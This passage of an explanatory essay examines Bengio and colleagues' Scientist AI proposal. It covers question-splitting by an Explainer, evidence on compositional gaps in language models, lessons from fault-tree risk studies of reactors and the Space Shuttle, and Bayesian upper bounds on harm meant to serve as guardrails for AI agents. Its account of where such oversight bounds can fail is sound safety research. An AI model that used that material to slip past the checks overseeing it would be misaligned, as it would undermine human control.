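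With the numbers above, each run ends at either 70% or 5%, and an average over 100 runs typically lands within about three percentage points of 24%. Rare routes to harm are easier to miss. If a scenario has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would almost certainly cause harm, 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time, and the average will leave out a risk of about 0.1%. That is as large as the break-even probability of 0.001 for the regulator discussed earlier, so the omission could change the regulator's decision.

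Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for computational efficiency, not an independent source of truth, because the network supplies all the probabilities. The exact posterior satisfies the identity for every z, so if the network matched the posterior perfectly, every split would give the same answer as asking the question directly. Splitting can therefore bring the network closer to the posterior when it has practised the parts more than the whole, but it can't add evidence. It may show that plausible theories give the same answer to a novel question because they give the same answers to all its parts. But if they give different answers about the tenth year of injection, splitting the question won't remove that difference.

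Splitting the question does make the answer easier to check, because the system can return the intermediate statements with the final probability. A government could then ask an oceanographer about the 50% and a stratosphere specialist about the 10%. According to Bengio and colleagues, training penalises a rationale that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion, because it would make the stated probabilities inconsistent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the reasoning current language models write out is not constrained in this way, and that structured reasoning might make Scientist AI more capable as well as more honest. Nobody has tested that prediction yet.

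### What is proved and what is assumed

Only the identity can be proved without assumptions about the world. To make the split useful, Scientist AI also depends on two premises, which Bengio and colleagues call Requirement 3.32 and Assumption 4.11.

Requirement 3.32 is that every variable in the future shares its causal mechanism with some variable in the past. For example, the same mechanism produces the monsoons of 1990 and 2040, so past data about it also bear on the future. Bengio and colleagues present this as a formal version of the idea that causal laws do not change over time. They impose it on the system rather than derive it.

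Requiring past and future to share the same mechanisms is reasonable for physics and chemistry, but it covers less than one might hope, because a mechanism can receive new combinations of inputs. In the formal model, a mechanism is a function that turns true-or-false inputs and some random noise into a true-or-false result. Suppose the monsoon mechanism has ten inputs, one for each of the past ten years, recording whether sulphate dimmed the sun that year. These inputs have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. The historical record includes combinations with no dimmed years and, after eruptions, with one or two in a row, but a ten-year sulphate programme would make all ten inputs true. Two functions can agree on every recorded combination and give opposite results for that one. Either function could be the mechanism that past and future share, so both satisfy the requirement, and the weight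 each gets depends on the prior.

In politics it is harder to show that the requirement is met. A neighbouring state that blames the programme for a failed harvest may react as it would to a dam built upstream, but nobody could show in advance that the mechanism was the same.

Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computing, the network will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data justify it. Part of the argument for it is that sentences reuse the same parts. But understanding a sentence is different from knowing whether it is true. A reader can understand "the sea cools for ten years under a layer of sulphate" without knowing how the cooling would affect the monsoon.

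Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether answers stay the same when somebody paraphrases or translates the question. Such tests could find misunderstandings, but a consistent answer could still be wrong.

The Explainer has weaker support than either premise. Its definition describes what it does, but does not ensure that the statements it proposes are the ones that matter.

### Whether splitting improves estimates

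In a classic 1994 study, the forecasting researchers Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested when people estimate a quantity better by splitting it into simpler quantities and multiplying them. They first reanalysed two earlier studies, in which splitting had made estimates more accurate for nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not for six others. They then ran their own experiments, with 280 participants, ten problems and 1,078 estimates. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made other estimates worse.

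A simple model of errors explains both results. Suppose you estimate a quantity by splitting it into four factors, and are typically off by a factor of two on each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of 2 to the power √4, which is four. That is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 100, but worse than one that is off by a factor of three.

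The probability of an unprecedented catastrophe seems to be the kind of extreme, uncertain quantity that people estimate better by splitting it into factors. But the model also assumes that people can estimate the factors much better than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong could check their participants' estimates against true values, so their factors were probably more ordinary than the behaviour of a permanently warmed stratosphere.

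The most direct test of this with AI forecasters comes from Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They had AI agents write 1,499 questions about real events, on subjects such as regulation, diplomacy, court cases and hurricanes. On a subset of these, splitting each question into sub-questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, or about 6%. About 29% of all the questions resolved as yes, so a forecaster who always said 29% would score about 0.21.

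The gain was statistically significant but modest. Bosse and colleagues describe the splitting as a way of putting in more research effort, so some of the gain may come from the extra research rather than the structure. All the questions concerned events due within about three months, so most of the whole questions were probably already familiar, and the test provides little evidence about cases where only the parts are familiar.

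Other experiments test whether a model that can answer each step of a question can also answer the whole question. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the "compositionality gap" as the share of cases in which a model answers both steps correctly but fails the combined question. A model might name a book's author and give that author's birth year, yet give the wrong year when asked in a single question when the book's author was born. Earlier researchers had found the gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and this study found it in newer models too.

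*AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on realistic questions that combine a common-sense step with an arithmetic step. Models could usually solve both steps separately, but they got only 51% of the combined questions right, an average gap of 29%. The gap was as large for models trained to reason at length as for the others. In mathematics, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same failure in 33% to 48% of problem families, depending on the model. After the researchers removed errors by the automatic grader, the range was 24% to 37%.

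These results are evidence that practice on the parts of a question isn't enough for a network to answer the whole question directly. A network could be right about droplets, oceans and winds and still give a poor estimate for the monsoon. The results are more favourable to the Explainer, because models do better when somebody lays out the steps. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested two-step questions in several languages and found that splitting them into explicit sub-questions gave substantially better results than asking the model to reason step by step.

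The mathematics study supplied a plan and also the correct answer to every intermediate step. It gave this help to a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 18 problem families that the researchers had judged to be genuine failures of combination. The model solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts. The original failures came from a different model, so the result doesn't show exactly how many of them the help would have fixed. In one of the two remaining families, Qwen3-8B had solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts at each, but it failed the whole problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers. A larger model given the same material solved that problem in six of eight attempts.

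Explicit steps can also make answers worse. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four models that take audio as input. Each had to find the right segment of a recording, work out the question in it and answer it. When the prompt set out these steps in order, all four models improved on factual questions, by 1.9 to 14.6 percentage points. On mathematical questions, two improved and two got worse, one of them by 11.2 points. Because the same instructions can help a model on one kind of question and hurt it on another, developers could not learn from testing a predictor on football or trivia whether explicit steps would improve its answers about untried technologies.

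### Choosing the parts

Most of these experiments had fixed steps, but the Explainer would have to find the steps itself. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's separate forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked models to name the cruxes in advance, then compared the list with the disagreements that appeared when models made the forecasts.

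The researchers used 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts of each, and 59 American college basketball games, with nine forecasts of each. For the basketball games, the model naming the cruxes could read all the scouting reports that the forecasts drew on. Even so, the lists of cruxes named in advance overlapped with the lists of actual disagreements less than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the two together at random.

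For example, one question was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. A model predicted that the crux would be whether the airline kept enough cash. But if the assessment of cash is the same in every forecast, it can't explain why the probabilities differ. Some of the disagreement was about how much weight to give a rival airline's recent bankruptcy.

The result is only an indirect warning about the Explainer. A step can matter a great deal without being a crux if all the forecasts agree about it. For example, the monsoon depends on droplets blocking sunlight, but no sensible forecaster would dispute that they do. The basketball forecasts also came from fairly small models, and none of the models had been trained to propose good intermediate steps, as the Explainer would be.

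CruxBench, a separate test that Reber and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring importance because it scores a crux by how far its resolution moves a prediction market. The best model was slightly better than chance at naming what would matter, scoring 0.016 bits against 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time of the resolution at random.

Reading one finished forecast gave a better list of cruxes than asking for them in advance, but still missed many. Comparing many forecasts was more reliable, which suggests that Scientist AI should draw many sets of statements from the Explainer and look for those that change the answer. The number of distinct cruxes levelled off at about five on the Metaculus events. For basketball it reached 28 after nine forecasts and was still growing, so there was no sign that even this method had found them all. None of these experiments involved estimating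 the probability of a catastrophe. The closest experience comes from risk studies of nuclear reactors and spacecraft, where missing steps and hidden links between the parts have been a recurring problem.

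## How such breakdowns have gone wrong

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long had to estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. They do this by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches, which fail often enough to count. The track record of these estimates is probably the best guide to how well a scientific predictor would do if it answered novel questions in the same way.

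An event tree starts from a mishap and follows it forwards. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years on average. The emergency cooling then either works or fails, and if it fails the core melts. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". Here the emergency cooling fails if its only valve sticks, or if both of its pumps fail. If the valve sticks 0.75% of the time and each pump independently fails 5% of the time, the cooling fails about 0.75% + (5% × 5%) = 1% of the time. The chance of a meltdown by this route is about 1 in 100,000 per year.

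A real reactor may have billions of such routes, according to Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), so analysts have to choose which ones to follow.

### Branches that nobody drew

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when part of a tree is missing. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that will not start and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Some students saw six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw only three of the named branches, plus the one for all other problems. The instructions warned both groups that the named branches probably did not cover everything. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

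| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree (29 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The missing branches accounted for 39% of failures in the full tree, so students who saw the pruned tree should have given "all other problems" about 46.8%. They gave it 14%, and most of the 39 points went to the branches they could see. Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They gave "all other problems" 22.7% when it should have been 61.1%.

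Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average did somewhat better than the students. They gave "all other problems" 21.5% when they should have given it 44.1%. They had moved about 41% of the missing probability there, while students with the same pruned tree moved about 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, with 13 seeing the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. This error is worse, because somebody estimating a catastrophe mainly wants the total probability. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for the effect and attributed it mainly to availability, the tendency to judge how likely causes are by how easily they come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to added to the effect.

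Experts have left out real branches too. On 22 March 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cable insulation at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire disabled so much equipment that for a time the only water reaching the reactor came from a small pump meant for another purpose. The largest American study of reactor risk came out seven months later, and Lewis and colleagues note that a reader would not learn from it that fire was an important way for accidents to start.

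### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times:

(1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose a fire or flood that disables all three occurs once in 1,000 times. The chance that all three fail is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or about a thousand times higher. Adding a fourth safeguard would barely change this number if the same fire or flood could disable it too, and neither would making each safeguard ten times more reliable.

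A shared cause also removes much of the warning that near misses give. If the safeguards were independent, a million emergencies would produce about 300 near misses, in which exactly two fail, and about one disaster, in which all three do. Engineers would have hundreds of chances to learn that something was wrong. With the shared cause, there would still be about 300 near misses, but about 1,000 disasters.

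Builders at Browns Ferry had broken the rules by running the electrical cables for separate safety systems close together. According to Slovic and colleagues, the fire there damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. They also cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.

Analysts can add a shared cause to a tree once they have thought of it. Its probability is then often the least certain number in the calculation, and it affects the answer more than the well-measured failure rates of the individual safeguards do.

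### Errors along a chain

Independent errors partly cancel, as in the earlier example of an estimate split into four factors, but errors in the same direction multiply. An analyst who understates each of ten probabilities by a factor of 1.5 understates their product by a factor of 58. This could easily happen if all ten came from the same handbook and its figures were too low.

Long chains can also give answers that are too low when people estimate each step without assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. A government that has already ignored nine warnings, for example, is more likely to ignore the tenth. If a disaster requires ten things to go wrong and an analyst gives each an 80% chance, the product is about 11%. It rises to about 60% if the right figure for every step is 95%.

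The arithmetic can also be wrong. Standard software reduces a tree to its minimal cutsets, the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident, and calculates from those. *Can We Trust PSA?* compares this shortcut with another method and reports that the shortcut gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

### Breakdowns that settle the answer

The way analysts divide a problem can change the result even if they leave nothing out. In the *Fault trees* experiments, people judged a cause to be more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

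Engineers face less obvious choices. The team behind the American reactor study needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, would all fail to enter the core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in 100 brought all three down together, it would be once in a million. The team did not know which was closer to the truth, so it took the geometric mean:

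√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

The ordinary average is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They calculated a failure rate from a test in Germany that had found an entire rod system out of action. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), which gave a rate four to five times higher than the study's.

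The team faced another choice when it analysed the Browns Ferry fire. The last four pressure-relief valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they stopped working when the tank was empty, five and a half hours into the fire. By then the reactor had cooled considerably. To estimate the chance of an earlier, more dangerous failure, the team assumed that valves fail at random with an average life of five and a half hours, which gives a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues point out that, by the same formula, a car that has just done 250 miles on a full tank would have roughly one chance in seven of doing 500 on the next.

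### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

That American study is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people on it for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. By then American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown.

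The team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It estimated that 100 reactors would give an average American a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. The probabilities were supposed to be right to within a factor of five either way. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, and the summary mentioned later cancers separately.

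The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged these conclusions, and the NRC appointed the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review panel that included past critics and defenders. The panel found the method sound but the uncertainty "greatly understated". The study's team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. It had too little data on some parts, and its treatment of failures with a shared cause did not convince the panel. Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the panel had no reason to think the risk estimate itself was too high or too low.

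Understating the uncertainty can still greatly understate the risk. The figure of 1 in 20,000 was a median, but decisions about expected harm depend on the mean. The team assumed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the unknown quantity follows a bell curve. If the 90% range extends a factor of five either side of the median, the mean is about 1 in 12,400. If it extends a factor of 30, the mean is about 1 in 2,400, with the same median.

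In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, according to a passage quoted by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power.

Two months later, on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation reached the public.

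A single accident is weak evidence about a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American plants had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by March 1979, so the chance of at least one meltdown was about 2% at the study's rate and about 20% at 1 in 2,000. Three Mile Island favoured the higher rate by about nine to one. It is stronger evidence against a claim in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which defended the study and judged its mean most likely 12 times too high. At that lower rate, the chance of a meltdown by the same date would have been about 0.3%.

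The accident also exposed a weakness in how analysts modelled operators. They had mostly considered steps that operators might forget or carry out wrongly, but these operators deliberately turned down a system that was working. Operators had made a similar mistake in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, with less serious results because that reactor was running at low power. The same manufacturer supplied both reactors, but it supplied neither of the two that the study examined in detail.

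However, the study had identified small leaks, interruptions to normal running and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had paid too little attention to these in its research and regulation. The study had also predicted that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history of the project, describes the accident as having rescued the study. The accident therefore supports the study's ranking of dangers more than its estimate of how often they would occur.

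### Counting meltdowns after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the emergency generators or the electrical equipment they needed, and the cores of three reactors melted. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site but had not acted on it. Estimates of meltdown risk at Japanese plants mainly covered failures that began inside the plant, so they left out tsunamis like this one, which disabled several safeguards at once.

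Comparing the estimates with the record after the accident gives different results depending on what counts as a meltdown and when the count stops. Reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by March 2011 and more than 20,000 by 2025.

| What counts | Number | Rate to March 2011 | Rate to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 6,700 |
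| Melted reactors, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2,500 |

Stopping the count just after an accident makes the rate look too high, so the last column is fairer. Estimates for existing reactors have typically been between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, below every rate in the table.

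If an estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year were right for every reactor, three or more accidents would occur in 20,000 reactor-years about 8% of the time, which is surprising but not impossible. Five or more independent meltdowns would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so seeing five would be strong evidence against the estimate, but the three at Fukushima were not independent. Counting reactors is right for estimating the chance that a given reactor melts down, but it is better to count accidents when testing an estimate statistically.

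Whether to count Chernobyl is also disputed. Its design differed greatly from the water-cooled reactors that the American study examined, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test. Excluding it leaves two accidents, but the reactor-years of similar designs should then be excluded too. Reactors have also improved since 1979, partly because of what engineers learnt from Three Mile Island, so the average over six decades probably overstates the present risk. This does not show that the estimates for present reactors are right, because a record of two or three accidents is compatible with accident rates that differ more than tenfold.

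Defenders of the American study had already used the operating record to support it. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study's prediction with the experience of reactors in the United States, worldwide and in the US Navy, and concluded that the estimated chance of a meltdown could not be too low. That conclusion is hard to maintain given the figures in the table.

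### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

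Estimates for a failure of the main engines varied in the same way:

- NASA management: 1 in 100,000
- engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne: 1 in 10,000
- engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center: 1 in 300
- an independent engineer advising NASA: 1 or 2 in 100

The 24 successful flights before the accident could not have supported the managers' figure, because a run that long is compatible with a 12% chance of disaster on each flight. Feynman compared the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters with earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100.

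*Challenger* was lost because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of those boosters. Two rubber rings sealed the joint. Pressure at ignition bent it and opened a gap, and on the cold morning of the launch both rings were too stiff to fill that gap, so the second could not back up the first. NASA had formally stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup in 1982, yet some of its managers and engineers went on treating it as one. Gas had damaged rings on earlier flights, once eroding a ring a third of the way through, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong.

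NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 flights is about 1 in 68, close to the engineers' estimate and about 1,500 times the managers'. A formal risk analysis for NASA in 1995 estimated about 1 in 130, roughly half the eventual rate.

The engineers' 1 in 100 was itself largely judgement, informed by years of work on the parts, so this does not show that fault trees beat judgement. But the managers' figure did not come from a calculation others could check, which meant nobody could point to the step that was wrong.

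### What the method does well

Lewis and colleagues could recalculate the control-rod estimate because the study's team had written down its assumptions. The strongest argument for the method is that a critic can replace one number in a tree and see how far the answer moves, which isn't possible with an expert's overall impression. But this works only if people can follow the calculation, and the panel found much of the study "inscrutable".

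Trees also help engineers reduce the risk they are estimating. The largest contributor to meltdown risk in one of the two reactors was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. By 1978 the reactors with this problem had already dealt with it. Around 1990 the engineers Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the heat-resistant tiles on NASA's Space Shuttle. They found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile damage, and warned about insulation falling from the fuel tank. In 2003 a piece of that insulation hit *Columbia*, though it broke a panel on the wing's leading edge rather than a tile.

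These successes are mostly in identifying which danger is greatest. A ranking can be right even when the absolute numbers are wrong, because an error that doubles every route's probability leaves their order unchanged. Lewis and colleagues therefore advised the NRC to use the method to set priorities and to be cautious about absolute probabilities unless there was enough data. The NRC now combines these calculations with engineering judgement when it regulates. Governments could similarly use a ranking to choose among aerosol designs, but the decision whether to start any programme depends on the absolute risk.

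There is less evidence about whether the method beats unaided judgement. Before the study, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, relied on a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, in 1957 the experts put the chance of the worst reactor accident at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, and the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. That accident required both the emergency cooling and the containment building to fail, so the estimate can't be compared with the 1 in 20,000 for any meltdown. The experts also had no way to estimate the chance of lesser accidents like the one at Three Mile Island.

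Experts also tend to be too sure of single estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe seven leading geotechnical engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. When people in such experiments set ranges that should miss the truth 2% of the time, the ranges miss it 20% to 50% of the time. Analysts make the same kind of judgement when they fill in a fault tree, so their overconfidence carries over into the tree unless somebody has checked their ranges against known answers.

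### What many breakdowns could repair

A system like Scientist AI could sample hundreds of trees for the same accident, as its Explainer samples many sets of intermediate statements. This would help most where the answer depends heavily on the choice of breakdown. If one tree gives 1 in a billion and another 1 in a million, the gap is a warning that a single tree cannot give. Scientist AI would also have averaged the probabilities instead of taking their geometric mean. With equal weight on the two control-rod models, it would have given 1 in 2 million instead of 1 in a billion.

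Training for consistency should reduce the error that the students made. The share of starting failures due to the battery doesn't depend on which tree a person is looking at, so a network that gave 26% with one tree and 43% with another would be inconsistent, and training could penalise that. But the penalty applies only if both trees come up. If no document mentions a branch and the Explainer never proposes it, the network can leave it out of every answer and still be consistent.

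Software could also avoid the arithmetic shortcuts, and searching thousands of accident reports would probably find causes that a small team forgets. Fires and stuck valves had happened many times before 1975, in power stations and elsewhere.

But trees that come from one system can fail together, just as safeguards can. Suppose each of 100 trees has a 30% chance of leaving out some important branch. If the omissions are independent, at least one tree will almost certainly include it. If there is also a 2% chance that the system cannot generate the branch, there is a 2% chance that all 100 trees will leave it out. Adding more trees doesn't lower that 2%, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Using systems from different groups would help only partly, because they would have been trained on many of the same books.

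Drawing more trees also doesn't supply missing data on shared causes. The system might well propose that a war could both stop the aerosol injections and prevent governments from sending food to places where the monsoon had failed. It would then have to estimate the probability of that war, and of its having both effects, from few precedents.

The system could do better than most analysts by giving the unlisted routes a probability, since an ordinary fault tree in effect gives them zero. Developers could collect the hazards that experts listed in advance for past technologies, then work out what share of serious harms came by a route not on the list. If that share was a third, and the listed routes for the aerosol programme added up to 4%, the total should be about 6%. The share would be rough, since records of what experts expected are incomplete and a programme to cool the planet may produce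 more surprises than a new aircraft does. This adjustment would also not cover the chance that the whole argument is flawed.

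## Harm bounds built from cautious theories

A guardrail doesn't need the exact probability of harm if it has an upper bound on it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to calculate one. They would take the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible given the data, rather than averaging over all the theories. The cautious theory that gives this maximum may well be wrong, but if the true theory is also among the plausible ones, the true probability of harm can't exceed the bound.

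They compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can outvote that member and approve something harmful. If it adopts its most worried member's forecast of harm, that forecast is at least as high as the right member's. Real theories are not equally credible, so the method also needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep.

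### Three theories about one technology

The regulator from the earlier example gains 1 from a safe technology and loses 1,000 in a disaster. Suppose three theories about a new technology remain after all the data are in.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.00008 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

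The last column sums to a posterior average of about 0.006, nearly all of it from theory C. This average is about six times the regulator's break-even probability of 0.001, so the regulator should refuse.

### When the data are a random sample

Let Dₜ be the first t observations, τ a theory and P(τ | Dₜ) its posterior weight. H = 1 means that harm happens, and x describes an action and its circumstances. The cautious theory, τ̃, is the one with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm:

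P(τ | Dₜ) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, Dₜ).

Proposition 3.3 applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. The true theory, τ*, must be among the theories considered and must start with a weight above zero. Then there is a number N such that, for every t from N onwards,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Dₜ) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, Dₜ).

In the example, C has the largest product, so the bound is 0.3. B would become the cautious theory only if C's weight fell below about 0.00027.

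The proof uses the fact that, with enough independent data, the true theory ends up with more weight than any other. N is the point from which it keeps that lead. If the cautious theory is a different one, it has less weight from N onward. Its weight times its probability of harm is still at least as large as the true theory's, so its probability of harm must be at least as large.

N therefore depends on the theories, their prior weights and the particular observations received, but not on the question x. Once the true theory leads, the bound holds for questions nobody has asked before as well as for routine ones. But nobody can tell when this has happened without knowing which theory is true, and the proposition gives no estimate of how long it takes.

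The true theory can take very long to overtake a rival that makes similar predictions about the record. Suppose the monsoon truly fails after 10% of large eruptions, while under a rival theory the figure is 11%. The rival's description is ten bits shorter, so it starts with 1,024 times the true theory's weight. Its log loss is higher by only about 0.0005 nats per eruption on average, so the true theory would need about 13,000 eruptions to catch up.

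Proposition 3.3 also requires every pair of theories to differ in what they predict about the observations. This is a serious restriction, because answers to novel questions depend on choosing between theories that agree about the record. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 0.1 and puts the probability of harm at 0.3. Another theory starts with a weight of 0.9, makes the same predictions about everything anyone will observe, and puts the probability of harm at 0.05. No amount of data will change their relative weights. Multiplying each theory's weight by its probability of harm gives 0.03 for the true theory and 0.045 for the other, so the wrong theory remains the cautious one, and the bound stays at 0.05, a sixth of the true probability.

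### When the data are not a random sample

Evidence about catastrophes is seldom a random sample. For example, the climate has been changing over the period the monsoon records cover, and an AI system's own actions affect what it observes next. Proposition 4.5 holds even if the observations aren't independent, and even if some theories agree about all of them.

It uses a different rule to decide which theories are plausible. The rule ranks theories by posterior weight, from highest to lowest, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more theories. The bound is the highest probability of harm given by any of the theories it keeps.

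Let i* be the true theory and P(i*) its prior weight, before any data. Let δ be the chance of failure that the user is willing to accept. If α < δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every t and every x,

P(H = 1 | x, i*, Dₜ) ≤ max P(H = 1 | x, i, Dₜ)

where the maximum runs over the theories i on the list after t observations.

In the example, A is always on the list. B has 0.08 of the 0.98 that A and B have combined, or about 8%, and C has 0.02 of 1.00, or 2%. With α = 0.05, the list contains A and B, so the bound is 0.001. With α = 0.01, the list also contains C, and the bound rises to 0.3.

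A bound of 0.001 is odd because it is below the posterior average of 0.006. The rule left out C, so it ignored a 2% chance that the technology is extremely dangerous. A regulator who approved the technology because the bound was no higher than the break-even probability would lose about 5 on average.

But the theorem hardly supports α = 0.05 here. It requires α to be below these values:

| Prior weight of the true theory | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
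| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 3 | 0.017 | 0.0033 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

If the three theories started with equal weights, α = 0.01 is small enough to keep the chance of failure within 5%, and the bound is 0.3. To use α = 0.05, the regulator would have to accept a chance of failure above 15%. If C started with a weight of only 0.02 and the data didn't change it, protecting against C at the 5% level requires an α below 0.001. δ corresponds to a significance level, for which 0.05 is a common choice, but α is easily mistaken for one.

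The regulator doesn't know which theory is true, so doesn't know that theory's prior weight. The ranking rule comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) used it for a system that learns to imitate a person. They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true theory's prior weight, and concede that somebody will have to estimate that weight.

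Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no list. This bound is the largest product of weight and harm, divided by δ × P(i*). With equal prior weights and δ = 5%, it is 0.006/0.0167, or 0.36. If the prior weight P(i*) is 0.02 instead, the bound is 6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Why one guarantee covers every question

The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, when the observations happen to resemble another theory's predictions. But the reciprocal of its posterior weight, 1/P(i* | Dₜ), doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting weight, P(i*).

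Any theory with a weight of at least α is on the list, because the combined weight in the rule never exceeds 1. So if α is below δ × P(i*), the true theory is on the list, and the highest probability of harm that any listed theory gives is at least the true probability. In the example with equal prior weights, C's weight has dropped from 1/3 to 0.02, which is 6% of its starting value. If C were true, the chance of its weight ever falling that far would be at most 6%.

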